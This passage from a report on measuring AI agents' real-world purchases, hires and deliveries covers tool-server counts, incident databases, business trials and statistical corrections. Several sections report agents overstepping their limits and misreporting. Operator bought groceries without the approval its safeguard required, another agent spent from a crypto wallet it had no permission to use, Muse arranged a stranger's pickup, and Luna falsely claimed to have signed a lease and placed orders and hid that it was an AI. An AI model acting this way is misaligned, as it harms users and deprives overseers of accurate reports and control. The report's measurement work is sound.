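Stein built the tool monitor as part of a continuing collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and its trial run covered payments. The authorities wanted early signs of agents that move money, especially in cryptocurrency, where transactions are hard to reverse. Claude scored each server from 0 to 4. A server scored 1 if it could only show payment information, 2 if it could create a payment request, 3 if it could pay through a firm such as Stripe, and 4 if it could pay directly, for instance by sending cryptocurrency. Human reviewers agreed with these scores 83% of the time.

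The number of servers that can execute payments grew slightly more slowly than the number of public tools of all kinds between January 2025 and February 2026, so its growth doesn't by itself suggest a rush towards agent payments. Payment servers increased 33.6-fold, from 47 to 1,578, doubling every 2.6 months. Over the same period, public tools increased 36-fold, from about 4,888 to 177,436, doubling every 2.5 months.

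The comparison is inexact because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. By February 2026, servers averaged 9.2 tools each. If that was also true in January 2025, there were about 530 servers then, and the share that could execute payments fell from 8.8% to 8.1%. If early servers were simpler and averaged five tools, there were about 980 of them, and the share rose from 4.8% to 8.1%. So the rise in the number of payment servers doesn't by itself show a shift towards payments. The total number of servers in January 2025 would show whether the share rose, and it should be easy to extract from Stein's data.

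Tools have also become much easier to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A programmer can now publish a payment server in an afternoon to see whether it works, so some of the growth in supply reflects better coding agents rather than more demand for agent payments. Monthly downloads of all servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million, faster than the number of tools, which suggests that demand rose as well.

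Even a real shift towards payments would be only indirect evidence of physical actions. Many of the payment servers handle cryptocurrency, which can be sent without any goods being moved. A shop's server that can place an order to be invoiced later might not count as a payment server.

The Bank's public statements show that developers can publish tools well before firms use them. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 1 April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, said firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that posed such a threat. The count of 1,578 servers is consistent with this, because it covers what programmers had published, not what banks were using. By the end of June, according to Seers, Breeden was saying that agentic payments and trading had exposed gaps that might need new rules.

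Stein presents tool monitoring as a first scan that helps authorities decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request. Monitoring is cheap and automatic and provides information early, but it can't identify who uses a tool. Surveys of regulated firms can, though they are slow and expensive. He says developers' own data would have good coverage if they agreed to share it, but warns that the riskiest uses may happen where the developer isn't monitoring.

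### A log query for physical actions

A developer or tool provider could pick out many physical actions with a fairly simple database query. Reviewers first label the tools, which is much less work than labelling calls because agents call the same tools repeatedly. They give each tool a route: goods, delivery, hired person, machine or other. They also mark whether a successful call commits someone to act, as completing a checkout does and searching for coffee doesn't. For hired work, the committing call is usually the one that confirms a worker, because posting a job is only a request. The checkout and payment protocols that Munday lists are a good place to start, since their calls have a standard form.

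The query then counts distinct accepted orders:

```sql
SELECT   c.week, t.route,
         COUNT(DISTINCT c.seller || '-' || c.order_number) AS actions,
         COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer) AS customers
FROM     tool_calls c
JOIN     tool_labels t ON t.tool = c.tool
WHERE    t.route IN ('goods', 'delivery', 'hired person')
  AND    t.commits = 'yes'
  AND    c.reply = 'accepted'
  AND    c.is_test = 'no'
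GROUP BY c.week, t.route;
```

Suppose the office agent reads the stock sheet, searches for beans six times, fails twice at the checkout and succeeds on the third attempt. The log contains ten calls, but the query returns only one action, the completed order. Counting by order number keeps a repeated confirmation from being counted as a second action. The number of customers helps show whether one busy office accounts for most of the total.

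Some of these columns are easier to fill than others. Grafana's *MCP Server Observability* describes monitoring software that already records which program called which tool and whether the call succeeded. The tool's reply normally includes an order number. The test column is harder to fill because a developer often can't tell a simulation from a real order. Customers could declare their test traffic, and the analyst should report calls of unknown status separately instead of guessing.

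The query would miss nearly all orders that browser agents place through shops' ordinary pages, because a call logged only as "click" has no route. Four-fifths of the agent orders that Forter detected in late November went through such pages. The developer of a browser agent could instead search the pages that the agent received after a checkout for order numbers. This would involve examining the contents of people's purchases, so it would require stronger privacy protection than a count of tool names.

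Shops and couriers with their own MCP servers could run the same query, with the advantage that they know which orders were real and receive calls from every company's models. PostHog, a product analytics company, already publishes live figures for its own server. In one week on PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, Anthropic's models made 64.8% of the tool calls and OpenAI's made 32.1%, so Anthropic's logs alone would have missed about a third. These shares rely mostly on agents reporting their own model. PostHog's tools don't move anything physical, but a courier could publish similar figures for parcels. The courier wouldn't know what the sender had asked the agent to do, so grading the bookings as instructed, delegated or standing mandate would also require the developer's record.

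## Using incident reports and fully logged trials

Incident databases cover agents from every developer. They may record an agent's bad purchase but not the thousands that went well, so they have no denominator. In trials where an agent runs a real business, the organisers can log every order and hire, but only for a handful of agents. Neither source can provide a count of agent-initiated physical actions, but trials can help correct counts from other sources, and incident databases occasionally reveal a kind of action that shops and payment firms wouldn't record.

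### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms involving AI, built mainly from news stories that people submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the tests for a new entry. The source must describe a specific event in which someone suffered harm or nearly did, and it must be likely that the harm wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI. Editors give each new event a numbered record and add later stories about the event to that record.

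These tests exclude most errands that go wrong. Ordering the wrong coffee beans, for example, is what the guide calls "ordinary friction". A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a purchase that the agent's own confirmation step blocked would usually be left out. The database also groups incidents with the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first one, so an agent that made the same mistake in a hundred homes might add only one incident to the total.

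Each record lists the date, a short description, the developer, the deployer, whoever suffered the harm and the systems involved. One of the system tags is "AI agent systems", so agents are easy to filter for. No field shows whether anything physical happened, so somebody has to read the filtered records to find out.

On 28 November 2026, the AI Incident Database's page for the tag *AI agent systems* listed at least 73 incidents. Most were digital, such as computer break-ins, deleted files and leaked passwords. Only two clearly involved a physical action.

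The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, from February 2025, passes the strict test that the Budapest, Barcelona and Porto cases failed. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. By his account, reproduced in the database, he had also given it his address and logins for grocery services that stored his card details. Operator spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery without asking him, despite a safeguard that was supposed to require his approval. This was a delegated action, though Operator's authority to make the purchase was doubtful. The eggs arrived at his door, and a photograph of the carton confirms the delivery.

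The other case is from September 2026, when Matt Robb, from Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Because Muse was selling to another individual, there may be no shop order or card payment to count. Incident reports are useful for finding such gaps in the data.

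Two more cases are borderline. One agent exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list, but a booking alone doesn't commit the gym to any specific work. Another agent sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide, which would count only if officers went somewhere because of it.

The tag doesn't show a reliable trend either. Of the 73 incidents, 57 have record numbers above 1600, and number 1627 is dated 30 July 2026, so most of them probably entered the database in the second half of the year. Agents were becoming more common, but the October version of the guide also expanded the vocabulary for agent systems, and editors don't have to tag older records.

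Even a detailed news story seldom has enough information to grade the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public reports generally leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. In Robb's case, Sood notes that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had, a question that would take Meta's logs to answer.

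### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD runs a much larger and almost entirely automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models also label each article separately, and a group's label changes if most of its articles have a different one. Another model writes each entry's title, summary and tags from three of the articles. The page gives two figures for the number of new entries per day, around 10 and an average of 30, so anyone calculating a rate should count the entries directly.

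OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Its fields include country, industry, type of harm, the AI's task and its level of autonomy. The autonomy field isn't a good way to find agents. The monitor showed 17 entries dated 3 or 4 October, and seven had the label "high-action autonomy". The seven included a robotaxi, a North Korean missile and the recommendation algorithms of social media companies. Only three were about AI agents, and none of the 17 entries involved an agent ordering goods or hiring anyone.

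Filtering for physical harm doesn't work either, because the field refers to injury and death. A speech by SoftBank's chief executive about the dangers of superintelligence has the tag "Physical (death)". OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent hired the staff and ordered the stock. That entry has no physical tag and no autonomy level, so both filters would miss one of the best examples in the collection. Searching the summaries for words such as "ordered", "delivery" and "hired", then reading the results, would work better.

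An entry can also represent any number of actions. OECD's *US Court Blocks Perplexity AI's Shopping Bots on Amazon* (2026) covers a lawsuit over purchases that Perplexity's shopping agent made on Amazon without Amazon's consent. It counts as one entry regardless of how many orders the agent placed. A single event can also have several entries. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event. One fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor produced two entries on consecutive days.

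### What developers have to report

The term "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The laws that now require reports set a much higher threshold than either database does.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act places a similar duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting workers. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025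 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the start date may have changed.

Neither Fowler's eggs nor an unwanted hire would qualify as a serious incident, although an agent that rejected applicants because of their race might well have breached fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

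- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

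An agent booking the wrong plumber would fall far below California's threshold for reporting incidents. If a developer lost control of an agent and a worker the agent had hired died as a result, the developer would probably have to report it. Forecasters wouldn't see the report, because California exempts these filings from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

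Developers can also disclose incidents voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of which happened in May or June. These disclosures can include misbehaviour that no journalist would have found, but the company chooses what to publish and when. A chart by publication date would show an autumn surge in events that mostly happened in late spring. The disclosures also seem to involve little physical activity. Apart from Fowler's eggs, the OpenAI incident closest to a purchase in the AI Incident Database's list involved an agent that paid fees on a test network from a cryptocurrency wallet it didn't have permission to use.

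### Why more reports need not mean more actions

The number of incident reports depends on how much agents do, how often it goes wrong and how often somebody reports it:

**reports = actions × incident rate × chance of being reported**

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 physical actions, 1% of them cause an incident, and people report 10% of those incidents. That makes 10 reports. If journalists become more interested and the chance that an incident is reported doubles, there will be 20 reports from the same number of actions. If the number of actions doubles while better agents halve the incident rate, there will still be 10 reports.

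Estimating the number of actions from incident reports requires knowing how often actions lead to incidents and how often incidents are reported. Nobody has measured either rate for physical errands. Suppose between 0.1% and 2% of actions lead to an incident, and between 0.1% and 5% of incidents are reported. Two reports would then be consistent with anywhere from 2,000 to 2 million actions.

Incidents probably become less likely to be reported as agents become familiar. Both clear physical cases in the AI Incident Database happened within about two weeks of a product's launch, when people were looking for stories about it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) was still covering the Toronto pickup three weeks later. The fiftieth unexpected pickup is unlikely to get the same attention. Reports could therefore fall while actions and harms both rise, which is also a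 problem for using incident counts as the outcome to forecast.

News coverage also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. The monitor also charts incidents as a percentage of all AI news events. That percentage has fallen recently, but it could fall without any drop in incidents if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as company share prices.

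### Trials of agents running businesses

In a trial, the organisers know which orders came from the agent, and they don't have to wait for a journalist to notice a mistake. Most of the best-known trials involve Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses.

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius had tools to search the web for products, email wholesalers and ask for physical help. It stocked tungsten cubes after a customer asked for one, priced some goods below cost and lost money. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves when Claudius asked. The email tool couldn't send real emails, and the same staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The restocking was therefore a real physical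 action, but no outside supplier had to decide whether to accept an order from an AI agent.

For the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including a way to collect payment before ordering. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's "CEO". Cash set sales targets and received reports through a shared chat channel. If Cash told Claudius to order something, that would still count as one action, graded by what a person had last asked for.

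Claude also ran a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices in late 2025, starting with $1,000. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Each completed order still counts as a physical action.

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, from December 2025, tested trading between agents. Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted ads, haggled and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and exchanged them. Shops' order data would not include these sales because, like the Toronto pickup, they were between individuals.

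Andon Labs went further in April 2026 by opening Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. According to Blooloop, Andon Labs signed the lease itself and let Luna choose the products, prices, opening hours and decoration. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs legally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). An agent at the company's café recruited a barista in much the same way.

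Luna made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the surplus included candles. According to the OECD's entry, Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and falsely claimed to have signed the lease and ordered products. Language models wrote that entry from news stories, so the details need checking. A false claim to have ordered something would inflate a count based on an agent's own log. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna didn't at first tell job candidates or suppliers that it was an AI, and admitted it only when pressed, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. A supplier might therefore have recorded an order from Luna as coming from a person.

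The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis ran a much smaller trial. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes how they gave an agent called Cass email and social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. They asked it to buy 50 paperclips. Cass found a bargain but couldn't get past the shop's bot checks, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage. Nobody delivered any paperclips, though the developer's log would have shown plenty of activity.

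Cass did better with a pothole in London. It found the right address, sent a complaint, and then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. If the complaint led the council to repair the road, the repair would be a physical action that an agent requested without buying or hiring anything. The council would probably have recorded the request as Fry's. The published account doesn't show that a repair took place, so the case belongs at the requested stage.

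Cass also designed a mug and opened an online shop. It sold nothing, even after the team threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. In another test, Fry posed as an engineer called George and persuaded Cass to hand over its passwords, which Cass then posted on a public website. *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026), a blog post, dates the release of Fry's video to May 2026. An article in Human Resources Director covered it in November, so using that article's date would place the trial six months late.

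### What the logs can calibrate

The published accounts of these trials are mostly anecdotes and a few totals. They would add little to a count, as the table shows.

| Trial | Published number of physical actions | Help that ordinary users wouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | None | The organisers restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler |
| Project Deal | 186 deals | Everyone involved had agreed to let agents trade for them |
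| Andon Market | Two hires; no total for orders | Andon Labs provided $100,000, signed the lease and employed the staff |
| Cass | No purchases or sales | The team set up the agent and watched what it did |

The full logs would be more useful for correcting other sources. An organiser could compare every order an agent recorded with the suppliers' invoices and work out how often the agent claimed an order that didn't exist. That error rate would help in interpreting developers' logs, which contain many similar unchecked claims. The organiser could also give a payment firm's fraud team an unlabelled mix of the agent's orders and ordinary ones, and see how many of the agent's orders the team identified.

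Logs can also show how much human work results from a single action. Under the rule of one action per agreement, Luna's two hires count as two actions, even though the workers may open boxes, fill shelves and serve customers every day for a year because of Luna's decisions. A forecaster measuring how much human work agents direct would need the hours worked as well as the number of hires.

Researchers could roughly estimate the chance that a failure is reported by comparing all the failures in a trial's log with those that reached an incident database. The trials so far would give far too high an estimate, because Andon Labs sent a press release about its shop, Fry was making a video, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s kiosk was in a newsroom. A fairer test would follow a few hundred ordinary offices whose agents nobody intended to write about, though it might run for a year without producing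 any public reports.

Trials can't provide the incident rate for ordinary use, because the organisers often try to cause trouble, for example by threatening to erase an agent's memory, which few office managers would do. The samples are also small. Even if all 186 exchanges in Project Deal had gone smoothly, a true failure rate as high as 1.6% would still be plausible. That calculation treats the deals as independent, but Claude models negotiated all of them and could have shared the same weaknesses.

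The number of orders in a trial also depends on its budget. Luna could order too many candles because it had $100,000, and a second shop with the same budget might double the number of orders from Andon Labs' agents without any change in how other people use their agents. Trial results go out of date quickly. Claudius began on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to how Muse handles a shopping list in December 2026.

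## Correcting and combining the counts

A raw count of agents' orders usually includes some that people placed, may include the same order twice, and leaves out orders that nobody recorded. Analysts should remove people's orders first, then remove duplicates, and then estimate how many orders are missing, because people's orders left in the data can inflate that estimate.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

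Two numbers describe how well a firm's detector picks out agents' orders that carry no mark. Sensitivity is the share of agents' orders that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of people's orders that it correctly leaves unflagged. With both, an analyst can work back from the flagged share to the true one:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

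Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They add the true cases the test detects to the non-cases it wrongly marks positive, which gives all the positive results, and then solve for the true share.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 orders, or 1.0%, as placed by AI agents. If its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity 0.995, the true share is 0.84%, or about 840 orders. The detector caught 504 of those, and the other 496 flags were false alarms among the 99,160 orders that people placed. If the specificity were 0.99 instead, false alarms alone could produce all 1,000 flags, and the estimate would be zero.

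Because people's orders outnumber agents' by more than a hundred to one, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates every day how many views go to posts that break its rules. If 0.1% of views go to such posts and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

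Manic put agents' share of Black Friday orders at one in 6,150, which is far below that. If a detector produced this figure, a false alarm on one order in 6,150 could account for all of it. Under Pinterest's rule, the figure would need correcting unless the false alarm rate was below one in 61,500. Showing that would take about 185,000 orders known to come from people, with no false alarms. A firm could easily get these by running its detector on orders from 2022, before AI agents could shop, so every flag would be a false alarm. The test isn't perfect, because people's browsers and shopping habits have changed since then.

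Orders that arrive through a checkout protocol are already marked as placed by agents, so analysts should set them aside and correct only the rest. Labels made by an AI model need the same correction as a detector's flags. In Anthropic's study, Claude labelled 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. A labeller that mislabelled one in 125 reversible calls could produce that share even if no calls were irreversible.

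An uncorrected series can also misstate growth. With the detector above, a tenfold rise in agents' true share, from 0.84% to 8.4%, would appear as a rise from 1.0% to 5.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share is too high when what is being counted is rare and too low when it is common. For this detector, the raw share goes from too high to too low at a true share of about 1.2%.

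### How sure the corrected figure is

Analysts must estimate a detector's sensitivity and specificity from orders whose origin they have established in some other way, and a small sample can make the correction almost worthless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

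An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the Covid-19 pandemic had the same weakness. It found 50 positives among 3,330 people, and the test had given two false positives in 401 validation samples. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concluded that the data couldn't establish how common infection had been. Another reanalysis, *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), estimated that 1.89% of people had been infected, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%.

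Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for errors in both the main data and the checked sample. If the firm had tested its detector on 200 known agent orders and 2,000 known human ones, the estimate of 0.84% would have a range of about 0.2% to 1.3%, and more than 90% of the uncertainty would come from the specificity estimate. Checking 20,000 human orders would narrow the range to between 0.6% and 1.1%. So when agents are rare, most of the checking budget should go to human orders.

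The interval is calculated as if orders were independent, but they aren't when one shop supplies thousands of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in correcting an AI model's judgements about scientific reviews. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the range from the results. An analyst of orders could resample whole shops in the same way.

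If the formula gives a share below zero, the sensitivity and specificity can't both be right for these orders, often because they come from a different population. For instance, a detector tested on ChatGPT's agent may miss most of Muse's orders. The firm should measure sensitivity separately for each major agent. When it improves the detector, it should also run the new version on old orders, so that better detection isn't mistaken for growth.

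If a detector flags nothing, no formula can recover the true count from its output. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Zhang, Wang and Lei also warn against measuring sensitivity in one unit and applying it to another. For example, the share of agents' visits that a firm detects shouldn't be used to correct a count of orders.

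### Removing duplicates

One grocery order can appear in four places. The rule is to keep the record from whoever accepted the request, here the shop, and attach the other records to it as evidence.

| Record | What to do with it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tool call | Attach | Evidence that an agent placed the order, and what its user had asked for |
| Shop's order | Keep as the one action | Acceptance, contents, value and date |
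| Payment | Attach | The amount, and the agent's identity if someone registered it |
| Courier's delivery scan | Attach | Evidence that the groceries arrived |

The record to keep is the marketplace's acceptance for a hired job and the courier's booking for a parcel that the agent sent itself. If the shop won't share its orders, the payment record can be used instead. A tool call with no matching record stays in the count of requests.

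Order numbers, payment references and tracking numbers are the safest way to match records. Matching on amount, time and postcode causes both undercounts and overcounts. Two neighbours who each spend £20 on groceries one evening might be counted as one order. One order might be counted as two if the agent authorises £46 but the shop runs out of an item and charges £43. Where these identifiers aren't available, analysts should publish the total under both a strict and a loose matching rule.

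### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of records. Suppose labour platforms identify 200 jobs that agents hired people for in a month, AI developers' logs contain 150 such jobs, and 30 are on both lists. The platforms recorded 30 of the developers' 150 jobs, or a fifth. If they also recorded a fifth of all the others, there were about 1,000 jobs. Chapman's formula makes a small adjustment that matters when the overlap is small:

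**total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1**

This gives 201 × 151 / 31 − 1, or about 978 jobs. The two lists together contain only 320, so the estimate implies that about 658 jobs are on neither list. The 95% range, accounting only for random error, is roughly 700 to 1,260.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same month and the same kinds of job, and every job could have appeared on either.
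- Every record is genuine. If 50 of the platforms' 200 jobs really came from people, the correct answer would be about 735.
- Analysts can tell exactly which records match.
- A job on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose there were 3,000 jobs, and 600 of them came from agents that are easy to spot, perhaps because they identify themselves. The platforms record 150 of those 600 and 50 of the other 2,400, while the developers record 120 and 30 respectively. The lists again contain 200 and 150 jobs, with an overlap of about 31, and the formula gives about 950. This estimate is less than a third of the true number because both lists mostly contain the same easily seen agents, and the error can't be detected from the figures.

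The opposite error occurs when being on one list makes a job less likely to be on the other. Most shops probably use only one fraud-prevention firm, so two such firms would share very few orders even if each detected every agent. The formula would then greatly overestimate the total.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions on a system where he knew the true number of actions. He repeatedly shut down the two programs that relayed the system's activity logs, so both logs lost records at the same time. In runs of 316 to 353 actions, Chapman's estimate from the two logs was too low by 54 on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then combined the logs into one list, compared it with a record of what the agents had changed by the end, such as edited files and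 sent messages, and used a wider interval. The new interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 90% of all runs if the 23 others he excluded for technical faults are counted as failures.

The two lists should come from different kinds of source. A developer's log and a courier's delivery scans are a better pair than records from two fraud-detection firms that look for the same signs in a browser. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair because both depend on news stories. When two sources supply records to each other, epidemiologists often merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely linked official registers of deaths before comparing them with church records.

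Theodoro's other experiments, with simulated losses, show how much exact matching matters. In one of two test environments, matching records by what the action did reduced the share of intervals that contained the true value from about 95% to 40%. In the other, duplicating 5% of the lines in every log reduced that share to 9%. The estimate also failed when an agent had a tool that could run many operations in one call and the logs recorded only the call. For shopping, the equivalent would be one logged call that places thirty orders.

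A third list lets the analyst check whether two of the lists are related, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. With only two, the analyst has to assume how strongly they are related and show the estimate that results. The strength of the relationship can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and 2 if being on the first list doubles a job's odds of being on the second.

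| Assumed odds ratio | Jobs on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 660 |
| 1 | 680 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 2,040 | 2,360 |

The middle column is the odds ratio times 680. To get 680, multiply the 170 jobs found only by the platforms by the 120 found only by the developers, then divide by the 30 found by both. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does a similar exercise for casualty counts, where lists of victims tend to overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated total rises with the assumed dependence. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives a formal method that needs only an upper and lower limit on the dependence. For agents, the range of totals for odds ratios from 1 to 3 seems more useful than the single figure of 978, because the easiest agents to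 identify are probably easy for everyone to identify.

### Scaling up for coverage

Coverage is the share of all relevant actions that a source could have recorded. If a firm screens a quarter of a country's online orders and finds 5,000 from agents, dividing by coverage gives a national estimate of 20,000. This assumes that agents place the same share of orders at shops the firm doesn't screen, which is doubtful if the firm's customers are mostly large retailers.

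Analysts can easily correct for the same gap twice. Dividing by sensitivity already adds back the agents' orders that the detector missed, and an overlap estimate adds back the jobs that both lists missed. The coverage correction should account only for activity that those sources could not have captured, such as orders at other firms' shops.

When a count covers only a small share of agent activity, the corrected estimate is very unstable. Lagonsin reports that only 2.3% of the legitimate agent sessions seen by Arkose Labs carried a verified identity. Anyone who counted only those sessions would have to multiply by about 43 to estimate the total. If that share rose to 4.6% and the multiplier stayed the same, the estimate would double with no change in what agents did.

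Usually nobody knows the coverage, so analysts should publish the result for a range of values. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a convenient way to do this. The analyst gives each uncertain quantity a central value and an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the truth probably lies between half and double the central value. A computer then draws thousands of random values for each quantity and calculates the spread of the results. If two multipliers each have a factor of 2, combining their extremes gives a factor of 4. If their errors are independent, the simulation gives about 2.7, because both errors are rarely large in the same direction at once.

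Mengesha and colleagues also withhold any estimate whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The earlier attempt to infer the number of physical actions by agents from two incident reports would exceed that limit, because its range of 2,000 to 2 million spans a factor of 1,000.

### One index or several series

A single index is easy to follow, but whoever builds it has to decide how many coffee orders equal one hired worker. The choice of weight matters even within shopping. Of the agent orders that Forter saw between September and November, the 10% that were for more than $500 made up at least 29% of the spending, so a series weighted by money would depend heavily on a small number of large purchases. In the same data, Grok placed 15% of the orders but accounted for 18% of the spending.

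Weighting by severity is closest to what a regulator wants, but it is also the hardest to do. The weights have to come from expert judgement or records of harm, and those records have problems. For example, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures, has one record per event, regardless of how many people were affected.

A small table with separate series for shop orders, courier bookings and hired jobs is a better default than a single combined number. Readers can apply their own weights, and an error in one series doesn't affect the others. If a newspaper or a minister needs one number, the publisher can add an index with fixed weights and print the weights beside it.

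### An invented month

All the figures in this example are invented. They describe one month in one country, and count physical actions that another party accepted.

A fraud-prevention firm screens 1,000,000 orders for goods and flags 5,000. Its detector has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.998. Couriers report 1,400 bookings from identified agents, but 400 of those match shop orders already in the data. The hired jobs come from the two lists of 200 and 150, and people have checked every record on both.

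| Step | Shop orders | Courier bookings | Hired jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 5,000 | 1,400 | 350 |
| Correct for detector errors | 5,017 (2,900 to 8,000) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Remove duplicates | None found | 1,000 | 320 |
| Add what nobody recorded | Already in the correction | No second list | 978 (700 to 2,360) |
| Assumed coverage | 20% (15% to 30%) | 50% (40% to 60%) | All platforms |
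| **Estimate** | **25,000 (9,600 to 53,000)** | **2,000 (1,700 to 2,500)** | **980 (700 to 2,360)** |

The range for shop orders covers sensitivities from 0.5 to 0.7 and specificities from 0.997 to 0.999. For hired jobs, the low end is the lower limit of chance variation, and the high end assumes an odds ratio of 3. Altogether, agents initiated about 28,000 physical actions, with a range of 12,000 to 58,000. This total range comes from adding the low ends together and the high ends together, which makes it wider than a simulation would.

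The corrected count, 5,017, is close to the raw count of 5,000 flagged orders only because about 2,000 false alarms happen to offset about 2,000 missed orders. If the specificity had been 0.995, the corrected count would have been zero.

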